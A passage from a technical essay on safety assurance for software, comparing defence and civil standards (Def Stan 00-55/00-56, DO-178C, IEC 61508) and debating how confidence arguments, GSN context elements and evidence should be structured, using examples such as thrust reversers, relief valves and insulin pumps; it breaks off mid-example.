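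The researchers also supplied five argument patterns. Four concern the software and its contribution to hazards. The fifth is for arguing that the software safety argument itself is sufficient, and it looks like a forerunner of the confidence argument. The main difference is that the later method attaches the reasons to individual assertions.

The interim standard contains no list of required techniques. Menon and colleagues deliberately left out guidance on how to develop the software because it would have contradicted the goal-based approach. They gave managers criteria for judging the argument and advised them to compare it with arguments from similar projects. This advice is reasonable for a company with a long record in defence, but a new supplier may have nothing to compare its argument with. Habli and colleagues point out that successful safety cases are hard to publish because they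 contain commercially sensitive data.

### The return of 00-55 and the current text

*Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* reports that 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards even after the ministry declared it obsolete. The paper also gives the ministry's need for "clarity and consistency" in buying software as a reason for bringing the standard back.

By 2014 the ministry had also added five principles to 00-56 for "programmable elements", its term for software and custom hardware. The first two require engineers to define safety requirements that address the element's contribution to hazards, and to preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down (Ministry of Defence, 2014). These two principles correspond closely to validity and traceability in the interim standard.

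The revived 00-55 covers the integrity of programmable elements in more detail. Its 2016 edition included a chapter on selecting standards and an annex on adopting an open one (Ministry of Defence, 2016). The current edition is *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (Ministry of Defence, 2021).

The current 00-56 is Issue 8, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). Its main change was to replace "should" with "shall" throughout the requirements, to avoid commercial ambiguity. Contractors can still negotiate exceptions, but must agree them formally with the ministry.

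Issue 8 also encourages contractors to use open civil standards, such as DO-178 for airborne software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, both of which set activities by level. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4 and Civil Standards* (Evans and Kelly, 2008) examined how well such standards met the principles of Issue 4, including evidence in proportion to risk. Under Issue 8, the contractor must show that the chosen standard is appropriate for the contract, identify where it differs from 00-56, and make up any shortfall. The contractor must also supply equivalent evidence for the safety arguments. A supplier of reverser software can therefore follow DO-178, but cannot use compliance with it as the whole safety argument.

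### How rigour rises with level

Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes how three civil standards use levels. Under DO-178C, the current version of DO-178, a separate system safety assessment gives each software component a level from A, where failure could kill many people, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. The level determines which objectives the developers must meet.

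IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. Developers must carry out the activities that it "highly recommends" at the relevant level, or justify omitting them to a safety assessor. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, works in much the same way, but its levels run from A (least strict) to D (strictest) and also depend on how well a driver could control the vehicle after a failure. For aircraft software, A is the strictest level.

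DO-178C's structural coverage requirement shows how rigour increases. Structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. The reverser software contains a decision with two conditions, that the aircraft is on the ground and that the pilot has pulled the lever.

| Level | Effect of failure | What the tests must do | Fewest tests for this decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | 3 |
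| B | Hazardous | Make the decision come out both ways | 2 |
| C | Major | Run every statement | 1 |
| D | Minor | No structural coverage required | 0 |

Suppose a programmer has written "or" instead of "and", so that pulling the lever deploys the reversers even in flight. At level C, a single test with the aircraft on the ground and the lever pulled is enough for coverage, and the reversers correctly deploy. At level B, the testers might add a test in the air with the lever untouched, and the reversers correctly stay closed. The level A criterion requires a test where only one condition holds, which exposes the error.

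Good testers would probably try pulling the lever in flight at any level, because under DO-178C they derive tests from the requirements and use coverage to find gaps in those tests. The extra rigour matters more for complicated decisions. A decision with ten independent conditions needs at least 11 tests under the level A criterion, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

The table does not explain why three tests give enough confidence when a failure could kill everyone on board, or why two are enough when the effect is hazardous but less severe. Full coverage also cannot reveal a condition missing from both the requirements and the code. If the reversers should deploy only when two separate sensors agree that the aircraft is on the ground, but the requirement and the code both specify only one sensor, the software can pass every test at level A and still be dangerous.

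#### The argument behind the objectives

Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, observe that none of DO-178C's objectives directly measures the software's contribution to safety, or even its correctness. They concern things an assessor can check, such as whether developers reviewed the requirements and achieved the specified coverage. An argument must connect these to the conclusion that the software is fit to fly, but people usually leave this argument implicit.

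The argument can be written out using the two-layer method. The primary argument, which corresponds to the safety argument, would be roughly that the high-level requirements reflect what the system needs, that the design and code implement them, and that the finished software behaves accordingly. The confidence argument would give the reasons for believing each step. Reviews by someone other than the author, version control and structural coverage would mostly belong in the confidence argument.

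For the reversers, the claim that they deploy only on the ground is the same at levels A and C. What changes is how hard the developers must look for evidence that it is false. Much of what a level adds is therefore material for the confidence argument, even though DO-178C presents it as a list of objectives. (The division is not perfect, since developers at the lowest levels also have to show less about the detailed design.)

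Writing out the argument also shows that DO-178C relies on a system-level safety analysis outside its scope, which supplies the requirements that developers start with. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that defects in requirements cause more trouble than defects in implementation. If so, increasing test coverage may improve safety less than a better analysis of when the reversers should deploy.

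### Failure rate, confidence or process

Engineers treat integrity levels as a failure rate, a degree of confidence and a set of activities all at once. IEC 61508 gives each safety integrity level (SIL) one range of failure rates for functions that run continuously and another for those that act only on demand. This table shows the upper limit of each range, as Habli and colleagues report it, and adds how much failure-free testing would support that limit with 95% confidence.

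| Level | Limit for continuous use, failures per hour | Failure-free test time | Limit on demand, failures per demand | Failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

For continuous use, testing on a single machine is impractical even at SIL 1. Habli and colleagues cite an estimate that testing for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which they associate with level A aircraft software, would take 114,155 years. This is a billion hours, and 95% confidence would require three times as long. Testing is much more practical for a shutdown system that acts on demand, since it may be feasible to run 30,000 simulated emergencies, provided they resemble real ones.

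DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, explicitly stated that developing software to a given level did not imply any failure rate for it. This is consistent, but inconvenient for the engineer who has to calculate the failure rate of the whole aircraft system. The hardware team can supply figures for parts that wear out, but the software team can report only that it followed the process for level A. Habli and colleagues think this may reassure a regulator, but the engineer learns little from it about the safety of the system.

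Habli and colleagues link integrity and assurance to different kinds of uncertainty. Integrity concerns how often the software will fail (aleatoric uncertainty, or chance in the world), while assurance concerns what people know about it (epistemic uncertainty). A standard that sets a target failure rate and accepts a good process as proof of meeting it does not justify the link between the two, which they call a large "inductive gap".

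The proposed remedy is an argument about the product. The example is software that prevents a long-range missile from launching too early, with a failure limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸. The designers use two different software components, so that one can still prevent a launch if the other fails. If the limit is treated as a probability and the components fail independently, each can have a failure probability of up to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. But if just 1% of one component's failures also disabled the other, the combined probability would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, 70 times the limit.

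Using two components is a design choice that lowers the failure rate. Engineers can support the claims about each component only with tests and analysis, which can increase confidence but do not make the component fail less often. Habli and colleagues want whoever writes the argument to recognise where it switches from integrity to assurance, and to show that the assurance achieved there is commensurate with the required failure rate. They then attach process arguments to the evidence, about matters such as the testers' competence. This approach is very close to the confidence argument of the following year.

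They give no formula for "commensurate", and leave the author and the reader to agree that the argument is sufficient. The worst-case limit that Bloomfield and colleagues derived connects confidence to failure probability, but requires more confidence than experts can usually justify. An explicit argument therefore makes the gap easier to see but does not close it.

Graydon distinguishes two roles for levels. A level specifies how much confidence people need in the system and in each component. It also determines what evidence the developers produce, so it roughly indicates how much confidence that evidence provides. Using the same label for both makes it easy to assume that the evidence produced for a level provides the confidence needed. For example, "This is level A software" may mean that a failure would be catastrophic, or that there is excellent evidence that one won't occur.

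An integrity level seems best read as a rule about process, chosen according to risk. The rule depends on an unstated claim that the process gives enough confidence. In IEC 61508, the failure rate is the target for the safety function, and completing the listed activities does not measure it.

### Do the tables justify confidence?

Critics doubt the unstated claim. Habli and colleagues quote Felix Redmill, who wrote that the processes for each SIL result from value judgements, and that following them carefully does not necessarily achieve the SIL. They also quote John McDermid's conclusion that the evidence does not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though McDermid accepted that this assessment was not conclusive. Hawkins and Kelly make a related complaint that IEC 61508 gives detailed lists of evidence but no reason why the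 listed items are enough.

Defenders usually point to aircraft software, which has an excellent safety record and whose developers have followed DO-178 for decades. Graydon and Holloway find this unconvincing because careful developers might have produced safe software under any standard. They also note that nobody has measured the correlation, and that doing so is hard because failures are very rare.

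If a fleet flies 10 million hours a year and its software fails dangerously once in a billion hours on average, there is a 90% chance that a decade will pass without such a failure. If the software fails ten times as often, the chance is still 37%. A decade without a dangerous failure is therefore only weak evidence that the software meets the lower rate. Graydon and Holloway compare relying on an untested standard to running an experiment, which is unplanned if nobody collects the data needed to learn from it.

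A standard may still be useful without justifying a precise degree of confidence. Developers may learn good practice from it, or it may keep incompetent companies out of the market. Certifiers can also make a developer adopt a safer design by threatening to refuse approval. Graydon and Holloway list these as possible meanings of the claim that a standard "works". Each is plausible, but none shows that the coverage required at level B is the right amount for a hazardous failure.

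The better defence of the tables is that they provide consistency. Under DO-178C, two competing suppliers know before they bid that level A requires a particular kind of coverage, and an assessor can check whether they achieved it. Under Issue 4 of 00-56, one supplier might argue that a few weeks of testing is proportionate to the risk while another budgets for a year of formal analysis. The cheaper bid may win, and the disagreement about evidence may emerge only when the software is almost finished. Habli and colleagues concede that judging the assurance of an inductive argument will always be subjective. The ministry's reason for reviving 00-55 suggests this had become a practical problem.

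But carrying out the same activities does not always justify the same confidence. Two teams can both achieve level A coverage, one with well-understood requirements and the other with requirements that omit a sensor. Their compliance records will look alike, but an assessor has much less reason to trust the second team's software. Assessors may also apply the tables inconsistently, since Graydon and Holloway mention anecdotes about lenient assessors.

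Grading the confidence itself does not help much either. Graydon describes a scheme by Rob Weaver that assigns assurance levels from 1 to 4 to the claims in a safety argument. Its tables show how levels combine. For example, two conceptually different premises at level 3 can support a conclusion at level 4. Weaver offered no evidence that the tables were sound and advised using them only with further justification. An assessor who relied on them alone would face the same difficulty as with DO-178C.

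Standish's tool for choosing among kinds of evidence gives developers more freedom while keeping a common measure. In his defence case studies, a diverse set of evidence achieved a level of compliance equivalent to that of a full process-based approach. This helps a supplier whose product has years of good service but few development records. However, the tool uses compliance with the process as its measure, so it cannot show whether that compliance corresponds to a safe failure rate.

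The ministry's present arrangement seems better than relying on either approach alone. A civil standard gives both sides a baseline they can price and check, and the contractor must still argue that it suits the system. For the reversers, the supplier could adopt the coverage required at level A without justifying it at length, and spend the effort on whether one ground sensor is enough. However, a busy contractor may complete the table first and then write an argument to fit it. An assessor can guard against this by asking which safety claim each item of evidence supports, and what the contractor would have done differently if the standard had not required that item.

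## Which claims belong to safety and which to confidence

To ask which safety claim an item of evidence supports, an assessor first has to recognise a safety claim. Hawkins and colleagues give rules for this, but no formal argument for drawing the line where they do. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The author of a safety argument asserts things that may be false, for instance that a test result supports a claim.
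2. A sceptical reader therefore needs reasons to believe these assertions.
3. A reason to believe an assertion does not itself reduce risk.
4. A safety argument should contain only what has a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard.
5. So reasons to believe belong in another layer, the confidence argument.

### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 is hard to deny for evidence, since a test can go wrong in many ways, but it is less secure for inferences. Hawkins and colleagues allow that a few inferences need hardly any defence, such as the division of insulin doses into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, wants the premises of every inference to guarantee its conclusion, so that all the doubt concerns evidence. If that were possible, premise 1 would cover much less than Hawkins and colleagues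 suppose. Premise 2 follows from premise 1, so it has the same limits.

Premise 3 is too broad. A pressure test does not make a relief valve open any sooner, so its result does not reduce risk. By premise 4, the result should then leave the safety argument along with the testers' qualifications, but Hawkins and colleagues keep it there as a solution. Premise 3 therefore has to cover only reasons that concern the evidence or the reasoning, not the system. The line then falls between evidence about the valve and evidence about the test, roughly where the CAA had put it with direct and backing evidence. That is a sensible place for a line, but it no longer separates reducing risk from raising confidence, because both kinds of evidence give reasons for belief.

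Rushby describes a confidence claim as one that strengthens belief if it is true but does not invalidate the claim it backs if it is false. This suggests a quick way to classify a claim, by asking whether the machine would be more dangerous if the claim were false and nothing else about the machine had changed. A relief valve that sticks makes the machine more dangerous, so the claim that the valve won't stick belongs to safety. The claim that the testers were qualified belongs to confidence, because the machine is no more dangerous if they weren't.

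Premise 4 assumes that the author argues over hazards. Rushby finds this too specific, because an author can also argue over an aircraft's operating modes (in the air, on the ground and in transition), over a system's components, or from its equivalence to a device already on the market, as American manufacturers of medical devices do. In one of his examples, a system must respond within 10 milliseconds. Its three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, so it meets the limit if whatever connects them adds no more than 1. None of these claims mentions a hazard, so an author can't classify them as safety or confidence claims by tracing a causal chain unless somebody has already worked out what happens when the response is late.

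But they are all claims about the system. Hawkins and colleagues treat "has a direct role in the causal chain" and "is about the system or its parts" as the same rule. The timing example suggests that these are different rules, and that the second is the one to keep.

Even if every premise held, the conclusion would not quite follow, because two kinds of claim can differ without needing separate arguments. In the textual notation Rushby uses, each step lists its premises under one heading and its confidence items under another, so a reader can easily tell them apart. To justify a separate confidence argument, Hawkins and colleagues need the further premise that people write and review arguments better when the two kinds of material are kept apart, and only trials can show whether they do.

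### Four hard examples

#### "Software developed to SIL 4"

Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) illustrates the notation with an argument about a control system. The top goal is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. Two goals support it: that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards, and that they developed the software to a safety integrity level (SIL) appropriate to those hazards. Lower in the argument, the primary protection system has SIL 4, the strictest level, and the secondary one has SIL 2.

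"Developed to SIL 4" describes what the developers did. The claim belongs to confidence because the control system would be no more dangerous if a careless team had happened to write the same code. But an integrity level also stands for a target failure rate, and a claim about how often software fails belongs to safety. Suppose an emergency arises once in 100 years, and the protection software fails on at most one demand in 10,000. The accident then happens at most once in a million years, which is the example's limit for one of its hazards. If the software really fails on one demand in 1,000, the accident is ten times as frequent. The safety argument must therefore include the failure rate, and the confidence argument can cite the SIL 4 process as a reason to believe it. If a regulator requires the process, "developed to SIL 4" is also a conformance claim.

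Rushby finds the example unpersuasive because one of the two top premises concerns hazards and the other concerns a method. He guesses that the fault-tree analyses lower down, which calculate how often two of the hazards occur, already assume some rate of software failure. He removes the software goal from the top and makes each SIL an assumption beside the fault tree that depends on it. He adds that the case would need different changes if the software itself caused hazards, and the example doesn't show whether it does. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group kept the two SILs in version 3 of the standard, and remarks that a reader could reasonably ask whether anyone has shown that they suit the hazards.

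#### "All hazards have been identified"

Authors have put this claim in many different places. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (2014), Graydon moved it when he revised the insulin pump argument he had helped write in 2011. A template in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), splits it in two.

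| Argument | Where the claim appears |
|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues, two-hazard example | An assumption without support |
| Hawkins and colleagues, insulin pump | The confidence argument for the list of hazards |
| Graydon, revised insulin pump | A goal in the safety argument |
| Rushby, revised control system | A premise, labelled as an assumption but supported by the hazard analysis |
| SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, software template | An assumption for the system's hazards, and a goal in a confidence module for the software's contributions to them |

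Much of this disagreement comes from wording. "The hazard log is complete" describes a document, while "The pump has no credible hazards other than these five" describes the pump, as Rushby's premise does. The two claims get different results under the quick test. If engineers controlled a sixth hazard but forgot to write it down, the log would be incomplete but the patient would be no worse off. A sixth hazard that nobody had controlled would put the patient in danger, so the claim about the pump belongs in the safety argument. The hazard team's competence and methods belong in the confidence argument.

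The claim that the hazard list is complete is still hard to classify, because nobody can tell by examining a pump that it has no sixth hazard. All the support comes from how people searched for hazards, so a claim about the system rests almost directly on claims about their work. Graydon's placement still seems the best of the five, because someone who reads only the safety argument can see that its conclusion depends on this claim. An ACP on the hazard list does not make that dependence obvious.

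#### A second independent test

Hawkins and colleagues list an independent source of evidence as a change to the safety argument, and wider test coverage as an addition to the confidence argument. Yet both may reduce the chance of a fault by the same amount. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the relief valve is set too high, and a laboratory's test reveals 90% of bad settings and never fails a good valve. If the valve passes, the chance of a bad setting falls to about 1.1%. If the valve also passes an equally good, independent test at a second laboratory, the chance falls to about 0.11%. It would fall to the same figure if the first laboratory had instead improved its test to reveal 99% of bad settings.

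We can sort the claims by subject, although the arithmetic doesn't justify sorting them this way. The second test's result goes in the safety argument because the test is about the valve, and the improvement goes in the confidence argument because it is about the first test.

A customer may, however, ask for the second test because the first laboratory's gauge looks unreliable. The new result is then both evidence about the valve and a check on the old result. The author can cite it in the safety argument and refer to it from the confidence argument, provided nobody counts it twice. This example supports Rushby's view that, where evidence supports a claim, the choice between "evidence" and "confidence" helps human readers understand the argument but has no technical purpose.

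#### A monitor that lowers risk and reveals faults

In the 2011 insulin pump argument, the pump's consistency checks appear in the confidence argument, as a reason to accept the assurance deficit about patients who alter their pumps. But the checks also sound an alarm that protects the patient. By Hawkins and colleagues' rule, the claim that the checks work belongs in the safety argument, because it is about the pump and the pump is more dangerous if the claim is false. None of the safety goals in their example mentions this claim. An engineer who later removed the checks to save battery power could read those goals and find nothing that depended on the checks.

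A monitor can also supply evidence. Suppose one catches 90% of dangerous doses and stops the pump, so that only a tenth of them reach patients. After a trial of 3,330 doses, its log shows no alarms. If the software commanded a dangerous dose once in 1,000, the chance of no alarms would be only 5%, so the engineers have 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. If the monitor actually catches only half of dangerous doses, five times as many reach patients, and the same log justifies only about 81% confidence.

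The same device can support both safety and confidence claims, so it helps to classify the claims rather than the device. "The monitor stops the pump" is a safety claim. "The monitor would have recorded a fault during the trial" is a confidence claim, because it gives a reason to trust the log. Both depend on the proportion of faults the monitor detects, so anyone who corrects that figure in one argument has to correct it in the other.

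### Rushby's case against two kinds of ACP

These examples at least have a best answer. Rushby gives one that may not, using seven objectives that DO-178C sets for reviewing an aircraft's software requirements. The claim is that the high-level software requirements correctly represent the system requirements, which state what the aircraft needs from the software. Two objectives bear on this directly: the software requirements must comply with the system requirements, and reviewers must be able to trace them back to those requirements. The other five are that the requirements are accurate and consistent, that engineers can verify them, that they follow the developer's standards, that their algorithms are accurate and that they are compatible with the target computer. Rushby arranges the seven in three ways:

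- Compliance and traceability are the premises, and the other five are confidence items.
- The five support a third premise, that the requirements are fit for purpose.
- Compliance and traceability are the only premises again, and fitness for purpose becomes a reason to trust the human review that supports compliance.

He has no strong opinion about which is best. Each is defensible, so whether a claim belongs to safety or confidence seems to depend partly on the argument the author builds around it.

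The objective of compatibility with the computer shows how a claim can be put in the wrong category. Rushby once worked on Space Shuttle software that chose which three thrusters to fire for a rotation. The specified method used three nested loops and could not run in the few milliseconds available on the Shuttle's old computers, but nobody noticed for many months. Rushby's first arrangement treats compatibility as only a confidence item. Without it, however, the software must either miss its deadline or depart from its requirements, so it looks much more like a premise of the safety argument.

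The strict rule about subject matter does not help here, because requirements are documents, and Hawkins and colleagues exclude claims about documents from the goals of a safety argument. Taken literally, the rule would move even claims of compliance into the confidence argument and leave the safety argument with few claims about software until somebody had written the code. An author can avoid this by treating a requirement as a property the system will have, which is probably what most engineers mean by the word.

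Rushby is firmer about where authors should allow doubt. He accepts that doubt about evidence is unavoidable, but thinks authors should eliminate doubt about reasoning if they can, since they choose their own premises. He knows of no good way to measure doubt about reasoning or to decide how much is acceptable. Confidence claims also cannot repair a weak inference. Suppose an author replaces the traceability premise with "the algorithms are accurate" and lists traceability as a confidence item instead. The two premises no longer establish that the software requirements contain nothing extra, and the confidence item does not fill that gap.

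He therefore agrees with Hawkins and colleagues that confidence claims should stay out of the main structure of goals, but rejects two of their three kinds of ACP:

- **On inferences, he rejects them.** The justification attached to a strategy should explain why the premises are enough. In his terms, a justification provides a warrant, meaning a licence to pass from premises to conclusion, whereas a claim is a predicate. He considers it a mistake to conflate the two.
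- **On context, he rejects them.** He follows Graydon in treating context as a definition of terms. A definition cannot be right or wrong, so there is nothing to be confident about.
- **On evidence, he keeps them.** Several items of evidence add up to a weight of support, and confidence claims can contribute to that weight.

Even for evidence, he suspects that many confidence claims would be better as direct evidence or assumptions. For example, DO-178C requires a separate team to do certain checks for the most critical software. He first labels this independence a confidence item, then decides that it is a necessary part of the evidence because it describes how people did the checks.

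Rushby's objection to ACPs on inferences works well for the steam tank, where the doubt was that steam from the relief valve may scald someone. Hawkins and colleagues' method puts this doubt in the confidence argument. Rushby would instead add the premise that steam from the valve reaches nobody. This seems right, because that premise is about the tank.

There may be interactions that nobody has thought of. Whoever writes the argument can make the inference deductive by adding a premise that the listed interactions are the only ones, but that premise is as doubtful as the original inference. In his own example, Rushby labels the control system's argument over hazards "deductive", then points out that it ignores combinations of hazards. He thinks the label still helps, because it obliges reviewers to look harder. He also accepts that some systems may be too complex for purely deductive reasoning,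 and that it may suit arguments about software correctness better than arguments about safety.

### What a context element means

The objection to context ACPs depends on what authors do when they attach context to a goal. In the GSN standard's example, the goal "Control system is acceptably safe to operate" has the context "Control system definition". Graydon finds three ways to read this:

| Reading | What a reviewer has to do |
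|---|---|
| The author claims that the system in operation matches the definition | Check it, because the conclusion may fail if the claim is false |
| The author identifies which system the argument is about | Understand it, because there is nothing to be true or false |
| The author points to a document with further details | Unclear, because readers may look up different things |

Under the first version of the standard, authors were not to use context for information that supports a claim's validity, which rules out the first reading. But Hawkins and colleagues rely on something close to that reading. When they cite a list of credible hazards as context, the argument works only if the list is complete. Graydon concludes that their context elements carry two unstated claims: that the document is what its name implies, and that it has every property the argument needs.

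He describes how this could lead to an accident. Two people each review part of a large argument. One sees the hazard log cited as context, thinks it is there to explain the term "hazard log", and so sees nothing to check. The other reviews the goals further down and assumes somebody has already checked the log. Neither checks it, and the system enters service with a hazard that nobody has addressed.

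Graydon proposes to allow only the second reading. Context would always take the form "X: Y", where Y explains the term X, and readers would interpret the argument as if Y replaced X wherever it appeared. An author could not give a term two explanations in the same part of the argument, or explain it in terms of itself. Anything that might be false would have to go elsewhere, usually in a goal. In his revised insulin pump example, the context defines the identified credible hazards as those in the hazard log, and a new goal states that the log contains all credible hazards.

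Context ACPs then have no purpose. The evidence for the new goal replaces the ACP on the hazard list. The part of the overall confidence argument that covered context would instead cover assumptions, justifications and goals cited from other modules. Graydon also sees no need for a confidence argument about the inference from the five hazard goals and the new goal. The only remaining doubt is whether the author copied every hazard from the log, and a reviewer will obviously check that.

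This is a clear improvement for the hazard list. It works less well for the pump itself, which Graydon defines as the device described in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers. If the factory ships something different, the term describes no real pump. The 2011 argument had an ACP for this problem, but the revised diagram has no goal stating that the shipped pump matches the design. A pump that a patient alters after buying it also falls outside the definition. The safety claim can then remain true even if the patient is harmed, and the 2011 deficit about tampering drops out of the argument although nobody has dealt with it.

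### The best reply from the York side

A definition may be impossible to falsify and still be the wrong one to use. Defenders of the York scheme can express this in version 3 of the GSN standard, which separates ACPs on links from ACPs on elements. An author can leave the definition unmarked and put an ACP on the link between it and the goal. The author then has to explain in the confidence argument why a pump "as shipped" is the right subject for a claim about patient safety. For a document that can contain errors, such as the hazard log, an ACP on the element concerns whether its contents are correct. Rushby wrote before this change, and his objection that a definition cannot be wrong hardly applies to an ACP on the link.

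A similar reply applies to inferences. A warrant may differ from a claim, but "these premises are enough" is either true or false, and people can collect evidence about it. The Object Management Group (OMG) takes this view in its standard data model for assurance cases. The model's propositions include the structure of an argument as well as claims about its subject, and an author can attach further claims about how much confidence a proposition deserves. An ACP also has a practical advantage over an ordinary justification, because GSN allows no supporting goals or evidence beneath the justification. If three specialists spent a month looking for interactions between hazards, a justification can mention their work in a sentence, but an ACP can lead to an argument that cites their report and its weaknesses.

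These replies justify keeping ACPs on links and inferences to record doubts that an author cannot turn into a claim about the system. They do not justify the 2011 treatment of hazard completeness or of the pump's checks, since the author can state both as claims about the pump.

They also do not fully remove Graydon's worry about the two reviewers. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group now says that a contextual statement makes an assertion, but it also allows context that only defines a term. An ACP shows a reviewer that there is something to check. Where a context element has no ACP, one reviewer may still take it as a definition and another as a verified fact.

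## Regress, duplication and the case for a single argument

The confidence argument behind an ACP has inferences, context and evidence of its own, and a sceptical reader can doubt those too. Suppose a laboratory tests the steam tank's relief valve 20 times, and the valve opens at between 7.0 and 7.3 bar each time. An engineer cites the test report in the safety argument as evidence that the valve opens below 8 bar, and cites a calibration certificate in the confidence argument as a reason to trust the laboratory's gauge. But the certificate may be out of date or belong to another gauge. The engineer could cite an audit of the calibration records, but would then need a reason to trust the auditor.

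Every argument faces this regress. A method that asks for a reason behind each assertion just makes it harder to ignore.

### Where to stop

Hawkins and colleagues complain that combined arguments give writers no clear point at which to stop. Under their own rule, a writer may stop at any artefact that no reasonable observer would deny is positive evidence. A calibration certificate qualifies, so the writer can leave out the audit.

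This ends the regress, but the standard is very low. Suppose engineers are 80% sure that the gauge is accurate before they see the certificate. The laboratory is careless and has certificates for 99% of its accurate gauges and 95% of its inaccurate ones. The certificate raises their confidence only to 80.7%, so it counts as positive evidence even though it is almost worthless. The Nimrod's thirty years of flying would also have met the standard, since a long record is some evidence of safety.

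The rule also applies only to credible support. Comparing cost with risk limits the work on known deficits, but nothing limits the search for them. A reviewer could reasonably ask who looked for deficits in the search itself.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, set a stricter standard for evidence. Assurance 2.0 is their method for writing an assurance case as an informal proof. They want authors to consider how strongly the evidence E favours the claim C over its negation, and one of the measures they discuss is:

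log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

For the certificate, this weight is log₁₀ (0.99 / 0.95), or about 0.02. Suppose the laboratory instead compares its gauge with a second one, and an accurate gauge passes this check 99% of the time but an inaccurate one only 5%. The weight is about 1.3, and a pass raises the engineers' confidence from 80% to 98.8%. An author may use evidence once its weight crosses some threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby don't set the threshold, and they expect people to apply the idea informally, but the certificate would fall below any sensible threshold.

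They stop work on the case as a whole when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision, and they call such a case indefeasible. The valve never needed more than 7.3 bar and the limit is 8, so a gauge error of less than 0.7 bar would not change the decision. Once the comparison has ruled out a larger error, nobody needs to ask about the auditor. An author could also stop there by using Hawkins and colleagues' claim that the safety argument is insensitive to the deficit. This seems a much better place to stop than their rule about positive evidence. Neither approach protects a team from doubts it has not thought of.

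### Support that runs in a circle

In the insulin pump example, Hawkins and colleagues rely on testing "elsewhere in the argument" to reveal errors in the design document. If the testers get their expected results from that same document, the support is circular:

```
The design document is correct
  because testing would reveal an error in it
    because the testers know the right dose limit
      because they read it in the design document
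        because the design document is correct
```

Suppose the engineers built the pump from the document, and there is a 1% chance that the document gives the wrong maximum dose. Testers who get the limit directly from doctors might catch 90% of such errors, which leaves a 0.1% chance of an undetected one. Testers who copy the limit from the document will catch none, so the chance stays at 1%.

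The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group does not allow loops in GSN. But this loop would not appear in the diagram, because "elsewhere in the argument" is text inside a goal, not an arrow. Splitting the argument makes the loop easier to miss, since half of it is in each layer. A loop can also be missed in a single argument. In Clarissa, the prototype software for Assurance 2.0, authors can link to other parts of the case in their explanatory text, but the software ignores those links when it checks the logic. A simple precaution in any notation is to name the exact test and say where its expected results came from.

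A more ordinary kind of duplication occurs when many pieces of evidence depend on the same process. If 40 test reports all rely on one version control system, an author who follows the patterns literally will defend that system 40 times. Bloomfield and Rushby would bundle each set of results with its provenance, such as the software version and the test oracle, and seal the bundle with a cryptographic checksum. Specialists can then review it outside the argument. An author who uses ACPs can save almost as much work by writing one confidence argument about version control and referring to it for all 40 reports.

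### Counting the claims

The patterns also impose a minimum size. The reduced two-hazard example has three goals and three ACPs, and this is what an author has to write before listing a single deficit:

| ACP | Claims in the pattern | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Sufficient confidence, plus credible support, deficits identified and remaining deficits acceptable | 4 |
| Context | Sufficient confidence, trustworthiness and appropriateness, plus the same three supporting claims under each of the last two | 9 |
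| Solution | The same as for context | 9 |
| **Total** | | **22** |

Each deficit adds a claim that the deficit is acceptable and one or two supporting claims. The three ACPs have five lists of deficits in total, so if each list has one deficit, the total rises to between 32 and 37 claims.

If the author also applied the patterns to the confidence argument, the number of claims would quickly become absurd. The four claims at the inference ACP involve at least one inference, one item of context (the list of deficits) and two items of evidence, so defending them would take another 31 claims. The author therefore needs a stopping rule, even a weak one.

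The method is less laborious than its 22 claims suggest, because they are standard wording that an author can copy. Most of the work is in writing the reasons that support them, which a combined argument would also need. But a reviewer still has to read through the standard wording to find what is specific to a particular valve or pump. Covering only the most important assertions reduces the bulk. In 2024, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* proposed separate operational arguments, which add to the number of layers.

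### The same evidence in four designs

The relief valve illustrates the alternatives. The laboratory's report is evidence that the valve opens below 8 bar, and engineers have three doubts about it. The gauge may have been inaccurate, but it agreed with a second gauge. The laboratory may have tested a different valve, but the serial numbers match. The third doubt is still open because the laboratory tested a new valve, and steam leaves deposits that may make a used one stick. The operator inspects the valve every six months, but nobody knows how fast the deposits build up.

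#### A separate confidence argument

With an ACP on the link between the claim and the report, the confidence argument has the nine claims from the pattern:

```
Sufficient confidence exists in the laboratory report
  |
  +-- It is trustworthy
  |     +-- Credible support: an accredited laboratory ran the tests
  |     +-- Deficits identified: inaccurate gauge, wrong valve
  |     +-- Deficits acceptable: second gauge, serial numbers
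  |
  +-- It is appropriate
        +-- Credible support: this is the usual test for such valves
        +-- Deficit identified: deposits in service
        +-- Deficit acceptable: inspection every six months
```

The doubt about deposits comes up under the heading "appropriate", and the safety argument still has only one claim and one report. But a sticking valve would make the tank more dangerous, and someone who reads only the safety argument won't learn about that doubt.

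#### Side-claims in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby usually divide an evidence step in two. Evidence first supports a claim about "something measured", which then supports a claim about "something useful". A side-claim states what else has to be true for the step between them to work:

```
The valve opens below 8 bar in service               (useful)
  |
  +-- Side-claim: in service, the opening pressure rises
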